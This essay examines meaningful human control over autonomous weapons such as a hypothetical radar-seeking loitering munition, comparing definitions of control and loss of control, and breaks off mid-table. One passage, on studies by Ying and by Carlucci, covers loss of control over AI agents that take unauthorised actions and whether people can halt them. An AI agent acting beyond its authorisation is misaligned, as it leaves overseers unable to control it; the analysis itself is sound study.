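# Meaningful human control of autonomous systems when events differ from what operators anticipated

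## How an instruction given in advance can fail to fit what happens

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used some kinds for decades, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Since 2014, governments have discussed how much control people must keep over such weapons in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Many governments and most campaigners invoke a standard called meaningful human control, which requires people to keep more than nominal control over a weapon's use of force. They disagree about what that takes, most sharply where events differ from what the operator expected. The person who activates the weapon instructs it for the situation they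 foresee, but it acts on those instructions in whatever situation exists when its sensors find a target.

Take an invented case. At 14:00 an operator launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors pick out a target and then dives into it. The instruction is to destroy air-defence radars inside an area of 10 square kilometres for two hours. The operator has fresh photographs of three military radars in open fields, with no civilians nearby. Any of these events might follow:

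- At 14:40 a crew tows one of the radars to a new position beside a clinic.
- At 15:10 a technician switches on a civilian weather radar whose signal matches the one the munition is searching for.
- At 15:30 the two sides announce a ceasefire.

Each event is a divergence, a difference between the situation the operator expected when giving the instruction and the one the system encountered, but the events have little else in common. The radar beside the clinic is still the military radar that the operator wanted to destroy, but a strike would now kill patients too. The weather radar was never a proper target and resembles one only in its signal. The ceasefire removes the reason for destroying the three radars, but a radar-seeking sensor could not detect this change because the radars are still in place and transmitting as before.

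### What the operator decides, and when

The operator's part is a pre-set instruction, which covers everything they fix before activation: the type of target, the area, the duration and any rules for stopping. The type of target is defined by a target profile, the set of sensed features that the system treats as a target. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a profile might consist of the shape, heat, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The technology can be as crude as a mine, which needs no artificial intelligence but counts as an autonomous weapon according to the ICRC.

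The operator has therefore chosen a description rather than three specific radars, and the system may attack anything in the area that fits it. The ICRC concludes that the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that negotiates on these weapons in Geneva relied on a similar distinction in its 2026 text. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, its chair distinguishes between a class of targets, within which the system selects, and a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified themselves.

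The operator's information ages between activation and effect. That interval ranges here from a few seconds to two hours, but real weapons can extend it much further. The Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition that also seeks out radars, can search an assigned area for up to nine hours. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, states that a commander is less able to predict outcomes when the area is wider, the period is longer or the environment is more complex, and when the weapon is less predictable or less transparent.

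The operator's mental model goes out of date. This model is their understanding of how the system works, what state it is in and what surrounds it, and they use it to predict what the system will do. It is accurate at 14:00, but at 14:41 it is wrong about the position of one radar. The operator may still understand the munition perfectly well, but they can't detect the error from their mental model alone.

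Radars are a relatively easy case for an instruction given in advance. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) groups them with missiles, tanks and warships as military by nature, and so unlikely to have become civilian by the time of the strike. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon reaches it. But even with a radar, the surroundings can change, another object can resemble it, or the war can end before the strike.

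Writers on these weapons often describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a person in the loop, the system proposes a target and waits for approval. With a person on the loop, it engages unless its supervisor stops it, and with a person out of the loop, it engages when nobody can stop it. The operator of the radar munition is on the loop if it sends back video and accepts a command to abort, and out of the loop once the enemy jams the radio link. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems, built for attacks that arrive too fast for a person to approve every shot. But a person's place in the loop is only a rough guide to control, because it leaves out what the person knows. A supervisor who can abort the attack but doesn't know that the building next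 to the radar is a clinic will not stop the attack.

### Three different faults

Suppose the munition destroys the weather radar. An investigator would have at least three explanations to consider.

Suppose a munition programmed to attack radars strikes one at a weather station. The instruction may have been wrong for the conditions. In that case, the target profile covered that make of weather radar, one was transmitting inside the permitted area, and the munition did as instructed. Alternatively, the system may have failed to carry out its instruction. The profile may have excluded weather radars but a faulty receiver misread the signal, or a navigation error may have led the munition to strike outside the boundary. Or the operator may have misjudged the situation. The operator had forty seconds to abort, but may have mistaken the white dome that the video showed on the station's roof for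 a military installation.

These failures need different repairs. Engineers and testers have to fix a receiver fault. If a profile also matches weather radars, it has to be narrowed, or the operator has to learn before launch what else transmits in the area. The misread video may call for a better display, better training, or more time than the forty seconds allowed. The failures can also overlap. If a map on the operator's desk already marked the weather station, the instruction was wrong because the operator had misjudged the area.

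Horowitz and Scharre describe a weapon that is lawful when it functions properly but could do great harm if it malfunctions or meets unanticipated situations. They treat both dangers as problems of controllability. Separating them is useful because in all three divergences of the radar case the munition can function properly. It finds a radar of the right type, inside the area and within the two hours, and destroys it along with the clinic's waiting room. Neither the operator, the commander nor the manufacturer wanted that result, yet no component failed and the instruction was sensible at 14:00.

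*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that one may be able to predict what a system will do and still be surprised by the results, because they also depend on the environment. Reliability therefore offers only limited protection against unintended results. For example, a munition that strikes every matching radar it detects is more dangerous to the weather station than one that misses half of them.

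### Where "meaningful human control" came from

People discussed human control over weapons before the phrase "meaningful human control" came into use. UNIDIR traces this discussion to sources including a 2010 statement by experts brought together by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Article 36, a UK organisation that works on law and policy to prevent harm from weapons, added the word "meaningful" in April 2013 in *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy.

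Ministers had promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would always remain under human control. But the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that would search an area for a particular type of target, much like the radar munition. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be a small technical step, and would be legal provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 replied that the government needed to define what it meant by human control. Nobody envisages even a fully autonomous weapon operating without a person setting some of its mission parameters, but Article 36 considered that alone "clearly not sufficient human control". It asked for three things in each individual attack. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area,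 the reasons for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects there. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Two months later a minister gave the House of Commons nearly the assurance that Article 36 had rejected. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the minister said that a few defensive systems could operate in an automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters. Parameters that a person sets carefully can still fail to fit later events, as happened when a crew moved a radar after the operator of the radar munition had set them.

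The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. It was a major theme when CCW states first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, and the International Committee of the Red Cross still used it in its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Why states and scholars disagree about "meaningful"

The extreme cases are fairly clear. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, and whose button fires a weapon. Although a human fires the weapon, human control is "far from meaningful". Their opposite extreme is someone who kills an enemy combatant with a sword. The radar operator falls between the two, having thought much harder than the person with the light bulb but knowing much less than the swordsman about who will be hit.

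People disagree partly about the purpose of meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre find two schools. One treats it as a principle of design and use that helps people comply with the existing law of war and adds no new duty. The other holds that existing law is not enough, and that a weapon that could comply with every current rule should still be illegal if it fails a separate test of human control. Supporters of the separate test worry most that nobody may be accountable if a weapon strikes the wrong target and no human chose that target.

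People also mean control over different things. UNIDIR lists the weapon system, its critical functions (such as selecting and attacking targets) and the individual attack as candidates. Article 36 chose the individual attack, but as Roff and Moyes concede, the law does not settle in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins. A two-hour operation over 10 square kilometres with three radars might be one attack or three. If it is three, then on their account a human must order each attack and exercise legal judgment over it, so a single instruction at 14:00 would not be enough.

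The dispute over how much the human must know perhaps bears most directly on cases where events diverge from the plan. In 2014 ICRAC asked that a commander know everything relevant about the place under attack, and notice and respond to any changes there since the attack was planned. By that standard, the radar operator loses control at 14:40. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a definition almost no past use of force could meet is little help in understanding what autonomy adds. They preferred Article 36's word "adequate", by which they meant enough information to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful. Their objection works well against requiring full awareness, but it does less to show that two hours of unsupervised search resembles a catapult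 shot, which lands within seconds of the decision to release it.

Governments also have interests at stake in this debate. In March 2026 a Reuters story in ThePrint reported that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. The Geneva draft at the time included the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control". At a preparatory meeting that September, Russia accepted that human control matters for compliance with the law but left its forms and methods to each state, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Turkey had already said, in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that it did not read the agreed text as requiring constant,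 direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. The conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of American and Russian opposition, according to the headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

An undefined term may still be useful. UNIDIR points out that the law of war already contains terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", that its treaties never define. Roff and Moyes go further and treat "meaningful" as a marker for work that negotiators have yet to do, and the final line as a political choice. That seems right about the diplomacy, but it doesn't explain the radar operator's position. Negotiators who want to draw a line still need some account of what is lost when a radar moves and nobody notices.

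### The same question without weapons

An instruction can fail to fit events in the same way when the machine is not a weapon. Roff and Moyes describe technology in general as a tool for turning a user's intent into outcomes in a particular context, and they conclude that the user needs accurate information about the intent, the technology and the context. A farmer might send a robot to spray weeds in a field until noon. A family might then sit down to picnic at the edge of the field, the robot might mistake a rare seedling for a weed, or the manufacturer might recall the chemical at eleven. In each case the robot would keep spraying as instructed. The stakes and remedies differ from those in war because the farmer has no enemy trying to deceive the machine, the law of war does not apply, and switching the robot off will usually do little harm.

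Whether the operator of the radar munition is in control between 14:00 and 16:00 depends on which of four competing accounts of control is used. If control requires an accurate mental model, the operator has it for as long as they understand the munition and its surroundings well enough to predict what it will do. If control requires anticipated and limited effects, the operator need not know which radar the munition will strike, but the profile, the area and the two hours must confine it to strikes whose consequences they foresaw and accepted before launch. If control is the ability to intervene, somebody must be able to learn of the clinic or the ceasefire in time and call the munition off. If control requires the system to follow human reasons or intent, the munition is under control only if it would hold back where its operator would have wanted it to, including in circumstances the operator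 never thought of.

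## Control defined by the operator's mental model

Some researchers hold that people control a system only while their mental model of it predicts what it will do, so control ends as soon as that model is seriously wrong. At 14:41 the radar operator still understands the munition as well as before but is wrong about the ground beneath it. These researchers would call this a loss of control, even if the munition never finds a target and nobody is harmed.

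The view draws on three fields. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. System safety is a branch of engineering that traces accidents to how people and machines control a whole system, not only to broken parts. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, is the general study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. Writers in these fields mean different things by "model", and the view is appealing partly because it treats those meanings as the same.

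### Leveson's four conditions

The system-safety version is the most practical. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) states that any controller, human or device, must have a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of that process, and a way of observing its state. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), in an article on safety management, give almost the same list but replace the goal with a "preference function", or ranking of outcomes.

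Suppose an installer connects a thermostat to a cooling unit instead of a boiler. The thermostat still has its goal of 20 degrees, a working switch and an accurate thermometer. But it was designed on the assumption that switching the unit on warms the room, so it keeps making a cold room colder.

Leveson argues that many accidents happen because a controller's model no longer matches the process. The controller may then give an unsafe command, leave out a necessary one, give the right one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The radar operator who does not call off the munition at 14:41 leaves out a necessary command because they think the radar is still in a field.

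The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant followed this pattern on a much larger scale. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) recounts how a pressure-release valve opened as designed but then failed to close. Its indicator light also failed, so the operators did not know the valve was open. A third of the water escaped from the reactor core. The operators had a clear goal, plenty of controls and some 2,000 alarms, but they did not find the open valve until two hours and twenty minutes into the accident, and some of their actions in the meantime were wrong. Scharre declines to call these actions human error, because the operators acted on the best information they had.

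A person's model has several parts, which can fail separately. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), which applies Leveson's approach to self-driving cars, distinguishes between beliefs about the environment, the automated controller and the process being controlled. It adds three steps by which people keep those beliefs current: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The radar operator could fail at any step, by missing the building in the video, seeing it without recognising it as a clinic, or recognising the clinic without realising that the munition is about to dive.

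Designers also have mental models, which may differ from the operator's. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that organisations compare and update these models regularly, since operators learn things in use that designers never see. Conversely, the engineer who wrote the munition's target profile might know that it matches two makes of weather radar, while the operator believes that it matches none.

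### Twelve conditions and three responses

A correct model is of little use to an operator who has too few ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, made this point precise in 1956 with his law of requisite variety, where "variety" is a count of distinct possibilities. In the simplest case, a controller meets one of *D* distinct conditions and answers with one of *R* responses. If no two conditions lead to the same outcome under the same response, as Ashby assumed, the number of different outcomes is at least *D* divided by *R*, whatever rule the controller follows.

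Suppose a crosswind can push a ferry off its line by any whole number of metres from 1 to 12, and the helmsman has three rudder settings, which bring the ferry back by 0, 4 or 8 metres. With twelve possible winds and three settings, at least one setting has to be used for four or more winds. Different winds under the same setting leave the ferry in different places, so at least four outcomes remain. A skilled helmsman can reach that minimum by correcting by 0 metres when the wind pushes the ferry 1 to 4 metres, by 4 metres when it pushes 5 to 8, and by 8 metres when it pushes 9 to 12. The ferry then always ends between 1 and 4 metres off its line. Even a skilled helmsman would need twelve settings to reduce the four outcomes to one.

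Reaching the minimum also depends on reading the wind correctly. A helmsman who mistakes a 2-metre wind for a 10-metre one will apply the largest correction and end up 6 metres off on the other side. However, the law concerns only the number of outcomes, not how good each one is. Three settings are enough if the dock is wide enough for a ferry that arrives 4 metres off its line.

The operator of a munition without a radio link can only let it continue. An abort command adds a second response, which can deal with many conditions the operator never listed, provided they realise in time that something is wrong and are willing to give up the mission. If the munition can ditch safely, it hits nothing, whether the radar stands beside a clinic, a school or a fuel depot. Ashby's formula, by which two responses to twelve conditions would leave at least six outcomes, doesn't apply here because it assumes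 that the same response leads to a different outcome in each condition.

Timing matters here as much as the number of responses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heating system that measures a room's temperature once a year. An operator who can abort at any moment but looks at the video only every twenty minutes has a milder form of the same problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the related point that a controller can never be fully effective if it learns of a disturbance only through the error it causes, because some error has to occur before it can react. A thermostat's error might be only half a degree, whereas the munition might destroy a weather station before the operator can react.

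### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances. If the title were true without qualification, an operator with a false model could not be a good regulator, and the mental-model view would be close to mathematically proven.

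The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It measures success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied and harder to guess. Suppose a regulator that minimises this entropy sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system. Both actions must lead to the same outcome there, since otherwise the regulator could lower the entropy by favouring one of them. A regulator that used only one of the two would do just as well, so the simplest of the best regulators take exactly one action in each state. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) writes this result as a function from the system's states to the regulator's actions, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

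Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby proved their result only for good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". The original proof also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes, and the radar operator lacks that knowledge at 14:41. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the entropy would be zero if a munition hit the clinic every time.

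Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement that applies more widely. They call an agent a good regulator if, from a suitable starting point, it and its environment stay within acceptable states indefinitely. An outside observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensor readings come in. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. This is how they account for simple artificial agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

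The mathematics therefore does not show that an operator with a false mental model has lost control. That claim needs evidence about people and machines, including accidents like Three Mile Island and experiments on whether operators notice unexpected events.

### Prediction and risk in autonomous weapons

Scharre expresses nearly the same idea in terms of predicting a weapon's behaviour rather than mental models. Because many autonomous systems run without live supervision, he divides effective control into two components. The operator must be able to predict accurately what the system will do in its environment, including the conditions under which it will fail. The operator must also be able to correct the system when it departs from their intentions. He defines a failure as a loss of effective control. The risk depends on how probable the failure is and how much damage the system could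 do before it stops or somebody corrects it.

A trained operator can see how a simple system works, but such a system suits few environments. People build more sophisticated systems to handle details they did not foresee, such as exactly when a self-driving car should brake, but this makes the system's behaviour harder to predict in any given situation. In Ashby's terms, the designer gives the machine more variety, which often leaves the operator with a less accurate model of it.

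Scharre argues that complex systems may behave as expected nearly all the time, while the operator cannot be sure where the exceptions lie. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line. The line's location was known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Scharre also cites a 2015 study of image-recognition systems that identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. An operator might learn how often such a system errs and still not know which objects will fool it. People can also misjudge what their own commands will do. In 2003, an American operator brought a Patriot air-defence battery to "ready", unaware or forgetting that it would then fire automatically, and it shot down a US Navy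 fighter.

Two existing anti-radar weapons show how prediction affects the decision to launch. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and is effective only against a known or likely radar, so the person who fires it can consider that particular radar and its surroundings. The original Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so its operator can judge only the military value and likely civilian harm of attacking radars across the area in general. Even if both weapons had the same flawed sensor, the Harpy would have more time and space to encounter an object that triggers it.

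A flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every other weapon of its type, so an operator who is wrong about one may be wrong about the whole fleet. People make mistakes too, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same one.

Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, Scharre argues that accidents in complex, tightly connected systems are inevitable over a long enough period. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a reply to this view from the field of system safety, concedes that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario but argues that a thorough hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accident. For example, if a munition's fuse reliably disarms outside the permitted area, the warhead cannot destroy a clinic there, whatever faults led the munition astray. People may therefore keep some control over a weapon even when they did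 not predict how it would fail.

### What counts as losing control

Chin and colleagues object that people who write about loss of control seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because success by chance is not reliable. They say control requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough variety to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall one. An accurate model is part of the loop, so it is only one of several things that control requires.

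On this view, loss of control is a matter of degree and depends on whose control and which goal is meant. A broken thermostat, for example, no longer controls the temperature, even if nobody is harmed. In the radar example, the operator may still have control with respect to the goal of destroying three radars after the ceasefire, because the munition will reliably pursue it. But the operator wanted the radars destroyed in order to win a war that has stopped. Unless they can revise the instruction, they have lost control with respect to that broader goal.

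Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) define loss of control by external effects alone in *The Missing Boundary*, a study of AI agents that carry out long computer tasks. An agent loses control when it takes an action that its operator has not authorised, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard prevents the change. Considering a forbidden action does not count, nor does an attempt that a safeguard blocks. An investigator can apply this test from records, without guessing at anyone's beliefs, but it leaves out danger that has not yet had an effect. Ying and colleagues seem to recognise this gap, since they also write of a "latent loss of control" that can become an external violation, though their definition does not allow for a latent loss.

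Other definitions fall between these. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, build on the approach Leveson set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. They say a controller has lost control once the system operates outside its safety constraints, the bounds the controller is supposed to keep it within. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, discuss AI agents inside the companies that develop them and ask whether people can still reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

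Suppose the radar moves beside the clinic at 14:40, nobody notices, and the munition's two hours run out before it finds a target. Applied to this case, the definitions disagree:

| Definition | What amounts to a loss of control | Has the operator lost control? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-model view | The operator's model no longer predicts what the system would do | Yes, at 14:40 |
| Barrett and colleagues | The system operates outside its safety constraints | Yes, if the constraints forbid searching for a target beside a clinic |
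| Chin and colleagues | The operator cannot reliably achieve a goal | Partly, because they can no longer rely on a strike that spares civilians |
| Carlucci and colleagues | People cannot intervene in time to prevent serious harm | Only if they could not have aborted a strike in time |
| Scharre | The system stops behaving as the operator intends | No, because it never attacks, although the operator's prediction has failed |
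| Ying and colleagues | An unauthorised action has an external effect | No |

If the munition hits the radar beside the clinic, whether the operator has lost control under Ying and colleagues' definition depends on what the operator authorised. The operator keeps control if the pre-set instruction is the whole authorisation, because the strike falls within it, but loses control if the authorisation also rules out attacks near clinics. The definition therefore has the awkward implication that an operator who authorises almost anything can hardly lose control.

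### Knowledge without power, and success without knowledge

An operator may understand a missile perfectly and still be unable to stop it. If an operator fires a HARM missile at a radar and sees an ambulance pull up beside the radar a minute later, their mental model is now accurate in every detail, including the point of impact, but they cannot change the outcome. It would be odd to say that they control the strike, and even odder to say that they regained control by noticing the ambulance.

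A supporter of the view can reply that the operator exercised control when they decided to launch, and would not have fired if they had foreseen the ambulance. Someone who could foresee everything in the next four and a half minutes would not need an abort command, because people want to stop an attack only when something surprises them. The reply is fairly convincing for a short flight but much less so for a two-hour search, since nobody can predict where every ambulance will be until 16:00.

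The defensible claim is that control requires the operator to have an accurate mental model while they can still act on it. Accepting the reply also means giving up the claim that an accurate model is enough for control, which Leveson and Scharre never made. Leveson requires a means of action, and Scharre requires an ability to correct the system.

Even that version has a problem, because a false model can still lead to the intended result. Navigators who steer by the stars treat the sky as a sphere turning around the Earth, and they still reach their destinations. Similarly, if the crew tows the radar 300 metres to another empty field, the operator is wrong about its position, but the munition follows the signal and destroys the radar as intended.

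Chin and colleagues' point about chance resolves some cases like this. If the operator has mistaken a weather station for a military site, and the munition happens to meet a real military radar first, the result is luck. But the navigators do not succeed by luck, and neither does a munition that homes on a signal wherever it comes from. A better reply is that these models are accurate about everything that affects the result. The navigator's sphere gives the right angles, and the radar operator correctly expected the munition to follow the signal. Conant and Ashby's theorem is compatible with this, because a regulator that is a "model" in their sense may treat many different states alike.

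On this revised view, the operator's model has to be right only about differences that change the result. That seems more plausible than requiring complete accuracy, and it partly answers Horowitz and Scharre's complaint that people have always fought without perfect knowledge of the target area. The drawback is that control can then depend on facts the operator doesn't know. An operator who doesn't know that the radar has moved also doesn't know whether it is now in a field or beside a clinic. They remain in control if it is in a field but not if it is beside a clinic, although their beliefs, evidence and conduct are the same in both cases.

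A supporter of this view could accept that operators can lose control without knowing it. A driver on black ice, for example, may have lost control of the car before braking and finding out. But this makes the view more useful to an investigator after the event than to an operator who wants to know during it whether they are still in control.

### The radar example

On this view, at 14:40 the operator loses control over an attack on the radar beside the clinic but keeps control over attacks on the other two radars. The operator regains control if the video shows them the clinic while they can still abort. This is true whether or not the munition ever finds the radar.

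In the weather radar case, whether the operator was in control depends on what they believed at launch. If they thought the profile matched only military radars, their model was already false at 14:00, more than an hour before the technician switched on the weather radar. If they knew the profile also matched this weather radar, expected it to start transmitting and launched anyway, their model was accurate. On this view, they were in control when the munition destroyed a weather station, which may make their conduct worse.

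The ceasefire is the hardest case for this view. Suppose the operator hears of it at 15:31, but the enemy has jammed the radio link. The operator's model is accurate, because they know that the munition will keep searching for radars until 16:00. If an accurate model were enough for control, they would be in control of an attack that they no longer want and cannot prevent. Leveson's four conditions more sensibly imply that they are not in control, but only because they have no means of action.

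## The view that control is secured by anticipating and limiting effects

Some governments and legal scholars hold that a person can exercise control over an autonomous weapon before activating it, by setting what it may strike, where it may search and for how long. On this view, the operator need not foresee every event after launch, provided they can foresee the effects the attack might have and limit them. If the enemy jams the radio link to a munition, for example, the operator can no longer call it off, but the limits they set before launch still apply.

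Foresters rely on this kind of control when they burn off undergrowth. Nobody can predict which bushes will catch or where a gust will push the flames. The crew first clears a firebreak, a strip with nothing to burn, around the area, then waits for a damp day and checks that nobody is camping inside. If the fire burns in an unexpected pattern but stays inside the firebreak, few people would say the foresters had lost control.

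Fixed limits also keep working when supervision fails. A timer still runs when the radio is dead or the supervisor is watching another screen. And no one has to list in advance everything that might go wrong. If the munition shuts itself down at 16:00, it cannot hit an ambulance that parks beside a radar at 16:10, even if its designers never considered that possibility.

Armies have long used weapons on these terms. In the transcript of 1 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), China's delegate points out that since the First World War there have been weapons whose operators cannot determine the exact moment of engagement, because something else sets them off. Landmines are the obvious example, but they also show how limits on a weapon's effects can be incomplete. A minefield covers a fixed area but stays dangerous indefinitely unless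 the mines disable themselves, so mines still kill farmers decades after the armies have left.

### What each limit does

The operating limits restrict target types, area, duration and number of engagements. Diplomats usually list them together, but the limits address different risks.

The target type determines what can trigger a strike. A profile that matches one make of military radar excludes buses, tents and people, but the weapon could still strike a weather radar with the same signal or damage a clinic next to a genuine target. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to ban those that target people. It found it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.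 A soldier can surrender within seconds, much faster than a crew can tow a radar.

A limit on area reduces how much ground the operator has to know about. With recent photographs, someone can check 2 square kilometres of farmland building by building, but nobody can do that for a province. A limit on duration restricts how old the operator's knowledge can become. It is also the only one of the four limits that helps if a ceasefire begins, because a ceasefire takes effect everywhere at once.

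A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from an error but does not prevent the first mistaken strike. It makes little difference for a single munition with one warhead, which can strike only once. But if an army launches forty such munitions together with a target profile that mistakenly includes weather radars, a cap of one strike for the whole group would spare every radar but the first.

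Limits are of little use if the system can change them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December draft under negotiation in Geneva, therefore asked states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human involvement, including through machine learning during use. It also asked that people be able to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that the weapon carry a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The "or" would let a self-destruct timer replace any ability to call off the attack, so that control rested entirely on limits set in advance.

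The group's 2023 report had already told states to limit target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 also sets limits on time and place. These limits reduce military effectiveness. Radar crews switch off their sets to hide from weapons like the munition, which circles for two hours so that it is still there when they switch them on again. Cutting the search to half an hour removes much of the reason for using it.

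### Prediction at the centre

Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control fits this view well. They require that operators have adequate information and make conscious decisions about using the weapon, and that proper design, testing and training give them effective control over its use. The radar operator could meet all of these conditions by 14:00, and none clearly requires a way to recall the munition.

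Roff and Moyes treat limits on time and area as only one part of control. They call for predictable technology and accurate information, and an operator could have both while exercising control entirely before launch. But they also call for timely human action, with the potential to intervene, and a framework that holds people to account.

The fullest version of the view is legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), which combines earlier proposals into five parts: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Weaponeering is a military term for matching the weapon and its settings to the target. Context control means shaping the conditions in which the weapon will operate, for example by restricting where and when it may search.

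Awareness comes first, because an operator who doesn't understand the weapon or its surroundings cannot choose sensible settings or limits. Awareness and context control together let the operator predict the weapon's effects. Prediction supports accountability, since it is hard to hold someone liable for a strike they neither intended nor could have expected.

Suppose the radar operator follows Kwik's steps. They learn from the manufacturer that the profile also matches one make of weather radar, and from a map that the search area contains a weather station and a clinic. They choose a smaller warhead, exclude a circle of 500 metres around each building, and cut the search to half an hour. Then they consider what the munition could still do, and if that includes anything they would not accept, they tighten the limits again or cancel the launch.

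In this account, limits therefore cap the damage and reduce how much the operator has to know to predict it. The second effect largely answers the objection that no commander can know everything about a target area, because the commander can choose a smaller area.

Kwik also describes how awareness fails. Operators may be poorly trained, overrate what the system can do, know too little about the surroundings, or trust the system so much that they stop checking it (automation bias). Each of these failures makes the prediction unreliable before launch, and tighter limits only partly compensate. An operator who does not know about the weather station will not set an exclusion zone around it, although limiting the search to half an hour gives the station's radar less time to attract the munition.

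This view is close to the mental-model view, except that the operator predicts a range of effects once, at launch, instead of having to keep a prediction accurate from minute to minute. Later surprises do not matter as long as the effects stay within that range.

### A calculation with invented rates

A simple model shows how much the limits can help. Suppose that relevant unforeseen events, such as a civilian vehicle stopping beside a radar, occur at an average rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour. This is an invented figure. A search of 10 square kilometres for two hours covers 20 square-kilometre-hours, so the operator should expect 0.2 events. If the events are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of at least one is

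1 − e^(−rate × area × time) = 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

With limits of 2 square kilometres and half an hour, the expected number of events falls to 0.01 and the chance of at least one falls to about 1%. Most such events would harm nobody. If one in ten led to a wrongful strike, the chance of one would be about 2% with the wide limits and 0.1% with the narrow limits.

The improvement is smaller if the army flies more missions. Twenty of the short searches cover the same 20 square-kilometre-hours as the long one, and the chance of at least one event during them is again 18%. However, the army can look at new photographs before each launch. A change that shows up in photographs can then go unnoticed for no more than half an hour, whereas an event early in the two-hour flight might go unnoticed for nearly two hours.

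Neither assumption holds exactly in war. Events are often not independent. For example, all the radar crews in a retreating enemy brigade may move within the same hour. For a given average rate, such clustering raises both the chance of an undisturbed mission and the chance that several things go wrong together. The rate is not constant either, since a road that is empty at 03:00 may be full at 08:00. An enemy who has worked out what the munition looks for may also create events deliberately, by parking radars beside clinics. Some events, such as a ceasefire, have no rate per square kilometre, so halving the search area does not make them less likely.

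The main weakness is that nobody knows the rate of events that nobody has imagined. Records can help with the familiar kinds. If an army logged 3,000 square-kilometre-hours of similar searches without a single relevant event, a rate above 0.001 would be hard to believe, because even at 0.001 there would be only a 5% chance of so clean a record. But observers log what they recognise as relevant, and a peacetime test range has neither refugees nor an enemy. The true rate in the first battle might be ten times the operator's estimate:

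| Limits | Chance of at least one event at the estimated rate of 0.01 | Chance if the true rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
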